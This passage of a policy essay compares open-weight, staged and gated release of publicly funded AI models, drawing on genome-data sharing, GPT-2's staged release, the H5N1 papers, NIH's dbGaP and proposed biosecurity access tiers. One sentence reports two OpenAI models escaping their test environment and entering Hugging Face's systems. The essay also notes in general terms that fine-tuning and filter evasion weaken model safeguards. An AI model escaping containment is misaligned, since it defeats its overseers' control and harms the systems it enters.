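Reproducing the model itself is much harder, because it also takes the training data and code. Tan and colleagues write that open weights provide "only the finished artifact". *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, makes the same complaint in its title. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases gave a proper account of its training data, which suggests the problem is common. People who care mainly about reproducibility should therefore want a stricter rule than open weights, closer to what Ai2 does with OLMo.

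A few projects go further still. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, the Marin project makes its whole research and development process public from the first day. This is probably AI's closest equivalent to the Bermuda rule. Posting weights when a model is finished is more like sharing data on publication.

Openness also lets outsiders look for faults. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that anyone can examine an open system, while only a company's own staff can see the inner workings of a closed one. Tan and colleagues add that when auditors test a model through an API, the company may monitor them and may be able to cut off their access. The researchers who compared how Apertus and Olmo refuse harmful requests in different languages did not need the developers' permission.

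Finding a fault in an open model does not fix it, however, because the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one. Close study also does not always require a public download. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, lets scientists run experiments on the internals of models it hosts on shared machines. It uses open-weight models, but a laboratory could presumably offer the same service for a model it had not released. Advocates of open weights can fairly answer that the laboratory would then decide which experiments to allow, and might be reluctant to help someone whose results could embarrass it.

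### Control by a few companies

In July 2026, during a dispute over a possible US ban on Chinese models, the head of NVIDIA shared an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that the signatories included Meta, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts on its website, argues that open weights increase competition, which prevents the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", and that customers who run their own models depend less on a single supplier. In September, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed a call from the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, for more American open models, on grounds of competition, local control and lower costs.

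Some of the letter's supporters stand to profit. NVIDIA sells more processors when more organisations run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. This suggests that open weights can shift power from companies that train models to companies that own hardware, though it doesn't refute the letter's argument. Tan and colleagues share the worry, calling weights "inert" without the computing power and tools to use them and warning that large firms absorb much of the work that volunteers contribute to open projects. Usage is also concentrated. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* cites research finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, account for 99% of downloads.

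A public model also has to be good to compete. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* argues that dependence on dominant commercial suppliers holds back public alternatives, and recommends strengthening fully open models. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the common good, describes the paper's central objective as ensuring that there is always at least one fully open model that can match the best proprietary models. Publicly funded language models are far from matching them. For now, releasing them openly probably helps researchers and speakers of neglected languages more than it weakens the largest companies.

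### Models that countries can run themselves

Most governments cannot afford to train a frontier model. The Tony Blair Institute argues that they can still do well, because most of AI's economic and strategic value will come from adapting and using models rather than building the largest ones. Open weights let governments do this without a foreign supplier's continued consent. A ministry that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep it running if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the service. It can also fill gaps the supplier has neglected. Tan and colleagues report that AI Sweden first trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages.

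This explains why a country needs weights, but not why it should share its own with other countries. Sweden could have shared GPT-SW3 only with Swedish hospitals and universities, through a gated download. A more convincing argument is that small countries depend on one another's openness. AI Singapore built its later SEA-LION models on weights that foreign companies had published. If every developer shared its models only within its own country, projects like SEA-LION would have no foreign models to build on.

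Geneticists faced this problem too. Branscomb recalled that some American political support for the Bermuda Principles depended at first on other governments following the same rule. A national AI funder that adopts open weights on its own cannot count on others to follow, although a joint funder such as the EU can at least hold every team it funds to the same rule.

ENS warns that adopting someone else's open model does not bring the expertise to steer or replace it. It recommends that adopters who had no part in a model's development have an exit plan.

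### How a model differs from a genome

Published model weights are closer to a finished tool than the genome sequences the Bermuda laboratories released. Someone who downloads a sequence can look up a gene, but needs other knowledge, laboratory equipment and often years of work to make anything from it. With the right hardware, someone who downloads a model can use it the same day for tasks such as writing software or proposing new proteins, some of which would otherwise require an expert.

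How much this matters depends on the tool. The AIFS weather model does skilled work too, and its release worries almost nobody. The precedent is weakest for models skilled at tasks that could cause serious harm, such as designing viruses or breaking into computers.

The cost of supporting users differs less between AI models and genome data than it first appears. Weights, like sequences, cost little to post, but users then need hardware, instructions and corrections. Genome data needed upkeep too, so the Fort Lauderdale attendees asked funders to pay for it. Tan and colleagues want governments to do the same for AI. They take seriously the objection that public bodies are slow and that private interests may capture them, but answer that public institutions also produced GPS and the internet, and that governments could better direct the money they already spend on AI. A funder with a small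 budget could still post the weights and promise no support.

Genome data and AI models differ most in how dangerous their release might be. The people who drew up the genome agreements worried about errors, patents and lost credit, and the "necessary risk" they accepted in Fort Lauderdale was that someone else might publish first. They do not seem to have considered the reference sequence itself hazardous. The project set aside 3% of its budget, later 5%, for ethical, legal and social questions such as genetic discrimination. When geneticists began to combine DNA with the medical records of identifiable people, funders turned to controlled access. Genetics is therefore a precedent for openness where release looks harmless, but it offers little support for releasing a model that looks dangerous.

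Brookings grants that the lack of guardrails in open models is "a fair critique", but points out that guardrails can also obstruct defenders. A hosted model that refuses to discuss attacks can't help someone find and patch a security hole. Brookings cites the July 2026 intrusion, in which two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to work out what had happened. The argument is good for computer security, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers and can sometimes fix a hole within hours. It is less reassuring in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

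Tan and colleagues rely more on institutions. They suggest that public funders make audits a condition of funding, and they cite a proposal with four levels of assurance. The lowest is limited testing by outsiders, which is roughly what companies allow now, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. They think public projects could make the top two levels standard. No public funder of the models released so far appears to have asked for such audits. If one did, and a model failed, the funder would have to choose between publishing the weights anyway and withholding them until the developers fixed the problem.

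## The case for staged release

Supporters of staged release also want publicly funded models to end up open, but they oppose releasing the weights immediately by default. They think a team should learn something from each group of users before admitting the next, and should decide beforehand what result would make it stop. A team that posts its weights on the first day may learn about a serious problem too late to act on it.

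### What a team can learn at each step

A full sequence has five steps, though few teams have used all of them. It starts with internal testing, in which the developers try to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it. The developers know the model best, but Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that judging a system's effects takes expertise from many fields, which one organisation rarely has. If the model gives much better help with a dangerous task than anything already public, the team should stop here.

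The model next goes to trusted testers, such as virologists, security researchers and speakers of languages that nobody on the team knows. They may find abilities that the developers had not thought to test for, which would send the model back a step. But testers who depend on the developer for access may be reluctant to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the testers.

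Hosted access lets the team see what a much larger group of people asks for. In comments to the US government, Hugging Face noted that people easily get around a host's content filters, which also sometimes block honest researchers. If users keep getting dangerous help before the host can stop them, the team has a reason not to release the weights.

A gated download then lets selected groups fine-tune the model and study its internals. Their work shows the team how easily other people can remove the model's safeguards. If the results are bad, the team should not take the last step of releasing the weights openly. But approved users can share the weights with others, so the team needs to be fairly confident that the model is safe before it lets anyone download it.

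Nobody has settled how long each step should take. Solaiman writes that substantial research on social effects generally needs several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Developers also don't always control the timing. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, and someone leaked the weights 12 days after that access began.

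### GPT-2

The best-known staged release was OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it worried about misuse of the larger ones. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights followed in May, August and November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that OpenAI did not announce its plan to release the model in stages until May.

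OpenAI released a series of increasingly large models to everyone, whereas the five steps above gradually widen access to a single model. OpenAI could not take back any model it had released, but each gave some warning of what the next might do. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

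Outside partners did much of this work, including researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. According to OpenAI's account of the final release, the medium, large and largest versions later scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the large one, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

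A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In August OpenAI estimated that a practical detector of machine-written text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. In November its own detector was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI released the largest model anyway. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it could not know about every threat.

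The nine months produced useful research, but it is hard to say what result would have stopped the release. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of that version could change its plans. It said in the same post that the Cornell results had made it more cautious. Unless a developer decides in advance what results would stop a release, it can find a reason to continue in almost any mixed set of results.

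The delay also depended on other developers' cooperation. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large version, and the Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own text generator, Grover. But by November others had published larger models than GPT-2, and OpenAI finished its schedule partly to provide an example of a complete staged release. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

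### The H5N1 papers

Public funders have faced a similar decision in virology. By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. That year, two NIH-funded teams altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

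The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The journals would leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, and only authorised researchers would receive them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was then no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of such risks. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board also had no legal power over publication. The journals held the papers anyway. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended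 the pause to about a year.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then the researchers had revised and clarified their papers, and the members had also received unpublished data about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority concluded that Fouchier's altered virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that health officials could use the results to watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought that it did appear to be both, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much in the near term.

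Collins (2012) accepted the board's advice on 19 April in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Dutch export-control law was still holding up Fouchier's paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about five months after the board's first vote, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

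The board changed its mind partly because it received new evidence, which seems to support waiting, but it also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, one of its members, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Without a middle stage, the board had to choose between publishing the results for everyone and withholding important details even from the people who could use them. An AI funder that intends to rely on gated downloads should set up the gate before a model needs it.

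The board also said funders should identify such dangers early in a project, not when a paper is ready to publish. A US policy released that March moved the review to the funding stage, and Epstein thinks the policy would have covered these experiments. A funder of AI models could likewise ask for a testing plan in the grant application.

Staged release may suit a model better than it suited these papers, because a team can host the model and watch what people do with it. The papers' reviewers had to guess what a hostile reader might do with the results.

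### Advice to the US government

Staged release was one of the options before the US government in 2024, when NTIA reviewed open weights under an executive order from President Biden. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* quotes a proposal from Anthony Barrett that developers offer controlled access first. They would publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a sufficient period and they were confident they could manage the risks.

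The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) proposed a milder approach it called "precautionary friction", which combined small delays and tests in proportion to the risk with a policy bias towards openness. The group, which included company researchers and outside experts, admitted that pilot schemes might be slow and that nobody had settled who would pay.

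NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restricting open models at the time, or to rule out restrictions in the future. The agency advised the government to monitor the models instead, compare the evidence it collected with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a model crossed one. The best closed models would serve as an early warning, since open models would probably gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it, because restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model.

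That lead time now looks short, at least in computer security. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, which is less time than most legislatures would need to pass a law.

The US government has done little to follow up on NTIA's advice. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models that July. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the Trump administration was reported in August 2026 to have exempted American companies' open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models. An American funder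 that wants its teams to release models in stages will probably have to write the stages into its own grants.

### Tiers for general-purpose models

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose tiers, in which a model becomes as open as its developers can show to be safe. They expect open release to remain appropriate for most models. If a model crosses a danger threshold but would clearly help science, verified researchers could download it. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled form of hosted access. A model that fits no safe tier would stay closed. (Biologists have proposed separate tiers for biological models.)

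A funder could combine a tier, which limits how openly a model may be released, with a schedule, which sets when it reaches that level. Choosing the thresholds is the hard part. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them but do not propose figures of their own.

They also describe developers using different standards. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. One team's caution achieves less when another team has already released a similar model, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

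### A schedule for one model

Suppose the university team with the European computing time finishes a language model with 30 billion weights on 1 February 2027, and the team's grant ends on 31 March 2028. The model fits on one large graphics processor, so the team can afford to host it on a small scale. The team might publish the following schedule before training ends. The dates and pass marks are invented.

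| Stage and starting date | Who has access | Test | What would stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing, 1 February 2027 | The team | Remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, then compare its scores on hacking and dangerous biology with those of the best open-weight model | A score more than five points above the existing model |
| Trusted testers, 1 April | 50 outside specialists | Two months of attempts to get dangerous help | One serious ability that the internal tests missed |
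| Hosted access, 1 June | Up to 5,000 registered users | Checks of usage records and reports of abuse | Repeated serious misuse that the host fails to block |
| Gated download, 1 September | 30 research groups | Each group fine-tunes the model and reports back; the team retests the altered versions | An altered version more than five points above the best open-weight model |
| Open weights, 1 December | Anyone | Last comparison, just before release, with the newest open-weight models | No later stage to stop |

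Suppose that in October one of the thirty groups trains the model further on virology papers, and its biology score rises to eight points above the comparison model's. The team cancels the December release, publishes its reason and sets a new date. The team could retrain the model without some of the data, or leave it with only the approved groups. It can also ask those groups to delete their copies, but it can't check that they have.

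The team might also pass the test later without doing anything. If a company publishes a stronger open-weight model in January, the gap may shrink below five points. The university's model would be as dangerous as it was in October, but releasing it would add less to what people can already do. If open models keep improving quickly, this will happen quite often, and some teams will mainly be waiting for someone else to release a strong model first.

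Most publicly funded models would pass the early comparisons easily, because they are much less capable than the best open models from companies. A team could then shorten the later stages.

### Delays that never end

Critics often object that temporary restrictions become permanent. Solaiman tracked releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers closed or limited their language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, but Özcan and colleagues report that as of July 2025 it had not opened another model since, although it planned to. Staging may not have caused this change, because companies also had growing commercial reasons to keep their weights private. AI Sweden, which had less to gain from secrecy, eventually dropped the application form for GPT-SW3.

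A published final date makes drift harder, especially if the team must give written reasons for missing it. The team may still run out of money. In the example, the grant lasts only four months beyond the planned open release, so one failed test could use up the remaining time. Staff would then leave for other jobs, and someone would have to keep paying for the hosted service.

A funder could hold back part of the grant for the last stage, or arrange for a supercomputing centre to take over the model. It also needs a rule for what happens if the money runs out. Automatic release would make the model public before its tests are finished, while automatic closure would let a team avoid release by working slowly. The funder could instead require release if the model has passed its tests so far and only routine work remains. Otherwise, it could either pay for the missing tests or announce that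 it has decided to keep the model closed.

### What the tests can miss

Tests may also fail to reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose one user in a thousand would discover a particular harmful use. Fifty testers with ordinary skills would have only about a 5% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Among 5,000 hosted users, the chance that someone finds it is over 99%, although the host still has to notice. Specialists should do better than ordinary users, but a month in which a few testers find nothing is still weak evidence that a model is safe, so the hosted stage is worthwhile.

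Hosted access can't reveal every risk of releasing a model's weights, even with thousands of users. Those users usually cannot alter the model freely, and no release schedule can test techniques invented later, such as a new method of fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues add that harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without standard tests detecting it.

Critics can argue that the early stages matter little because only the last one is irreversible. This is mostly right, although the gated stage can also become irreversible if a copy leaks. The reversible stages improve safety only if they might change what the team does at the irreversible ones. OpenAI learned a good deal from the early stages of its GPT-2 release in 2019, but perhaps nothing that would have changed its decision to release the full model.

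How often staged release would change a decision depends on how many models are dangerous and how good the tests are. Suppose one model in a hundred is too dangerous to release and the tests catch half of these. Out of 200 teams, two would have a dangerous model, and the tests would stop one. The other would be released on schedule, and 198 teams would have delayed a harmless model by ten months. Those delays could still be worthwhile if the prevented release would have helped someone start an epidemic. But a funder could avoid most of them by running the internal tests on every model and reserving the full schedule for models that come close to the pass mark or work in a field where a mistake could kill many people.

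## The case for gated access

Supporters of gated access think some models should go only to people who have proved their identity and, if the model is dangerous enough, explained why they want it. Staged release usually leads to a public download, but a gate may be permanent. The closest precedent comes from NIH, which helped to enforce the Bermuda Principles but keeps the DNA records of individual research volunteers in databases that only approved scientists can use.

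### How dbGaP works

The best known of these databases is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, a controlled-access repository at the US National Library of Medicine. It holds volunteers' DNA data and information about their health and traits. Under its 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy, NIH expects scientists who produce large-scale human genomic data with its funding to deposit the data in a repository of this kind. The policy replaced one from 2007 that already had two tiers of access, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*.

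A professor who wants to study diabetes using data from an earlier heart study can request the data through NIH's dbGaP. *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* says applicants must be permanent employees at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers cannot apply, but they may work on the data under an approved supervisor.

The professor writes a paragraph or two about the planned research, and an official who can sign for the university approves the request. It then goes to the dataset's data access committee, which consists of NIH staff. The committee mainly checks the plan against the terms on which the volunteers gave their data. If the volunteers agreed only to research on heart disease, the committee should turn the diabetes project down. It may also ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or the results might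 stigmatise a group. Many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as an inadequate ethics letter or a professor who named themselves as head of IT.

The professor and the university must also accept a contract, the Data Use Certification. NIH's current version limits them to the project described in the request. They may not try to identify the volunteers or pass the data to anyone NIH has not approved, so a collaborator at another university has to apply separately. They must report any leak within 24 hours of discovering it. NIH posts the professor's name and project online. If the university breaks the terms, NIH can cut off its access to every dataset under the policy.

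Since January 2025, users have also had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on outside organisations' computers. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern", which include China and Russia.

Access lasts one year. The professor then reports on the work and either applies to renew or closes the project and destroys the data. NIH's *Data Use Certification Core Elements* (2008) already required destruction when access expired. Destruction depends largely on the professor's honesty, because NIH has no practical way to search every university's computers for leftover copies.

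NIH had approved 42,292 requests by July 2018 (NIH, 2018). It now expects about 1,100 investigators a year to make four requests each, and estimates that each request takes the investigator 45 minutes and the university's official another 30 (NIH, 2026). These times cover only the forms, not the wait for a decision or the cost of meeting the security standard.

### Closing and reopening the summary data

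NIH once let anyone download summaries of the data in dbGaP. A summary might give the share of a study's patients who carried a particular DNA variant, but it contained no individual records. This looked safe until 2008, when Nils Homer and colleagues showed in *PLoS Genetics* that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled sample, even if that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it.

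Their method compares the person with the pool and with a similar reference population, one DNA site at a time. Let Y be the variant's frequency in the person, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether they have no, one or two copies. Let M be its frequency in the pool and P its frequency in the reference population. For each site, the method calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

D is positive if the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. Suppose a man has two copies of a variant whose frequency in the population is 50%. A pool of 100 people that includes him should have a frequency of about 50.5%, so D is about half a percentage point. That is too small to notice at one site, where chance alone moves the pool's frequency by about 3.5 points. But averaging over 10,000 similar, independent sites reduces the chance variation to 0.035 points, which makes the half-point difference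 obvious.

Anyone who tries this must already have the man's DNA profile. They learn from the pool that he took part in the study. If everyone in the pool had schizophrenia, they also learn his diagnosis.

NIH moved the summaries to gated access in August 2008. It made most of them public again in November 2018, after deciding that the benefits to research outweighed a small privacy risk. Institutions could still ask NIH to restrict sensitive summaries, such as those about a stigmatised condition or a small, isolated population.

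NIH tightened access when someone discovered a new attack, and loosened it when the risk turned out to be small. In 2008 it could not recall the summaries people had already downloaded, which is a reason to start with restricted access to an AI model when nobody yet knows what an attacker could do. But NIH then took ten years to lift a restriction it decided most studies did not need, so a funder that gates a model should probably set a date for reconsidering the decision.

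### Models trained on gated data

In March 2025 NIH applied its contract to AI models. Approved users may still train generative models on controlled-access data if NIH has agreed to that use. But NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes the finished model, including its weights, as a "data derivative", which the contract restricts in much the same way as the data. Users may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though for now they can renew the project to keep the model.

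NIH is concerned that models can memorise parts of their training data and reveal them later. Attackers can also try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, much the same question that Homer and colleagues answered for pooled DNA. Model weights may therefore reveal information about the people whose data was used in training.

A team that trains a generative model on dbGaP data cannot publish the weights. If another grant required open weights, the team would have to leave out the controlled data or ask for an exception. Some publicly funded models are therefore already under a gated-access rule, and it is strict enough that even the team that built a model must eventually delete the model.

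The rule may be broader than it needs to be. Some training methods add random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the weights, and a model trained that way might be safe to publish. NIH seems open to this. In its May 2025 *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NIH described the ban on sharing as a temporary pause and asked for ideas about preventing leaks. The request closed that July, but NIH does not appear to have published the guidance it promised.

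NIH has not relaxed its other rules. Its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) covers people who use controlled-access data to build software and infrastructure rather than to do research. They get access for two years at a time and must destroy the data and all derivatives when they finish. In October, NIH (2026) announced the Bio Genesis Mission, which will prepare existing biomedical data for training models of human biology. If those data include controlled-access records, NIH will have to decide who may have the models.

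Hosted access may solve this problem. NIH already allows it for some imputation servers, which compare a person's results from a cheap genetic test with other people's data to fill in the parts of the DNA that the test skipped. A scientist uploads the test data and gets back encrypted results, without receiving the controlled data used for the comparison. The server deletes the files after seven days. A similar service could let outsiders use a generative model, although it would need protection against people who try to extract training data through their questions.

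In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed letting approved users run their own imputation servers if a federal agency funded or operated them. This was a small part of a draft policy that would require controlled access for eleven types of human data from NIH-funded research, including genomes, health records and facial images. Scientists could share such data openly only if the volunteers had explicitly agreed and the scientists' institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. Summary results would typically stay open.

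The draft also requires a controlled-access repository to review requests before granting them, confirm who is asking, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a security standard. NIH would not count a repository that only registers its users. By that standard, the download page for Apertus, where people just agree to a use policy, would not count as controlled access either.

AMIA (2026), the American medical informatics association, asked NIH for more flexible rules based on risk instead of fixed types of data, and asked it to support AI development inside controlled environments. NIH published the responses in April in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) but has not adopted the policy. The draft was still under consideration as of a November update to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes.

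The draft covers only data about humans, so even if NIH adopts it, a scientist could put the genome of a dangerous virus online without breaking its rules. People who want to restrict access to prevent misuse have had to design their own restrictions.

### NTI's four risk levels

The most detailed design for gated access to biological AI models comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort models into four risk levels and allow more people to use a hosted model than to download one. They developed the framework through six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop.

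| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in the laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, if they also have a reason to use the model | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
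| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | The same, if they also have a specific project that needs the model | Identified users who have a reason to use the model |

Above the first level, the requirements are one step looser for a hosted model, because the host keeps control of it and so needs to know less about each user.

At the first step, an automated system could check an email address or phone number, and the provider would confirm that the user belongs to a relevant institution or group. If access requires a reason, the user might also have to show identification or join a video call, and point to publications or an employer that does related work. If access is for a specific project, the provider would look at the grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello borrowed many of these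 checks from companies that make DNA to order. Because those companies ship a physical product, they often go further with risky orders and ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

The levels also affect how users may share a copy. Anyone can pass on a level 1 model. Level 2 licences would let users share the model only with other legitimate users, and level 3 and 4 licences would forbid sharing. The provider could also let approved users work with the weights on a protected machine from which they cannot download them.

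Developers choose a level by considering how someone might misuse the model. Carter and Butchello would consider a higher level if the model was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. The level 2 example resembles Evo 2, which Arc Institute let anyone download. Under this framework, Arc would probably have asked for something like an institutional email address first, unless leaving out the viruses was enough to place the model in level 1.

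The framework's main weakness is this uncertainty about how to assign the levels. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that nobody has established a method, and their interviewees had often judged the risk of their own work case by case, with little guidance. Two careful teams could put the same model in different levels, and a team that wants its model widely used has a reason to choose the lower one. A funder that adopted the framework would probably want outside specialists to check the rating, at least for models near the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

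Similar gates already exist. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. The company also has commercial reasons for this restriction, but the example shows that a provider can set different rules for using a model and for downloading it.

### Gates on the training data

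A funder could instead restrict the data that make a model dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for new pathogen data, based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of concern; covers most biological data | None |
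| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more harmful or transmissible than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

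At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY does this with English health records. If a scientist trained a model there on the most hazardous data, the weights would have to stay in the system. NIH has a similar rule for models trained on human genomes, though its purpose is to protect privacy rather than to prevent an attack.

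Bloomfield and colleagues base the proposal on early evidence that a model's dangerous abilities depend on its training data. Evo 2 and ESM3, a protein model, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out. Some members of the group then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it improved. They suspect that laboratory measurements of what each mutation does are more useful to a model than DNA sequences alone. If models can learn the same things from sequences, which are far more plentiful, the levels would need revising.

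Restricting access to some data could make it safer to release publicly funded models with open weights. Someone who downloads an open model cannot easily train it to design viruses without the right data, so a funder could restrict a few datasets and leave many more models open. But the proposal covers only new data, and the sequences of many human viruses are already public. It might slow the growth of dangerous abilities, but it would not remove those that models can already learn from public data.

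Bloomfield also led a version of the proposal published in *Science* in February 2026. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes the *Science* version's focus as new virology data, especially data that link a virus's genes to how it spreads or evades immunity. The post also cites existing privacy controls on data, including those for NIH's All of Us research programme, as evidence that scientists can work under such restrictions. Restrictions could do harm when laboratories need to share data quickly, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

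Neither proposal would gate most publicly funded models. Bloomfield and colleagues want no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data, and Carter and Butchello expect few models to reach the higher levels. Neither scheme covers a national language model or a weather model. The proposals therefore give little support to gating everything by default, which would have to be justified by general caution.

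### Protecting the people in the data, or everyone else

dbGaP is a direct precedent for gating a model trained on people's DNA, because the volunteers have the same interest in their privacy whether a scientist publishes their records or a model that has memorised them. It is only an analogy for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because restricting access to that model would protect third parties, whereas dbGaP's restrictions mainly protect the people in the data.

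The biggest difference between gating NIH data and gating a dangerous model is consent. NIH uses volunteers' informed consent to decide whether their data should be open or gated, and the committee uses it to decide which projects to allow. The people who might die in an epidemic have given no comparable consent, so a committee for a dangerous model would have no such terms to apply. It would have to judge whether the applicant is honest and whether the project could do harm, and an applicant's employment and publications are only rough evidence of either.

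Bloomfield and colleagues criticise vague American rules that asked scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They want technical definitions that leave little to local judgement. That may work for data, where a rule can name virus families and types of experiment, but it is harder for a general model, whose developers may not fully know its abilities.

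The contract may also deter attackers less than it deters researchers. A professor who misuses dbGaP could lose access to data their career depends on, and so could colleagues at the same university. Someone planning an attack has less reason to care about those penalties. Gated access meant to prevent attacks therefore has to screen out dangerous applicants beforehand, while dbGaP can rely more on penalties afterwards. Checks like NTI's would force an attacker to invent a job, a project and a colleague to vouch for them. That would probably stop most amateurs, but a state's weapons programme could do it easily.

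A single leak by an approved user could also do much more harm with a dangerous model than with a genome repository such as dbGaP. A leaked dbGaP dataset mainly harms the volunteers and their relatives, whereas leaked model weights could affect anyone. Occasional violations might therefore be acceptable for a genome repository but alarming when the access controls are meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons.

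Gating access to a model stops being useful once stronger open models appear, whereas people's DNA stays sensitive for their whole lives. A fixed review date is therefore even more important for a model than for genome data.

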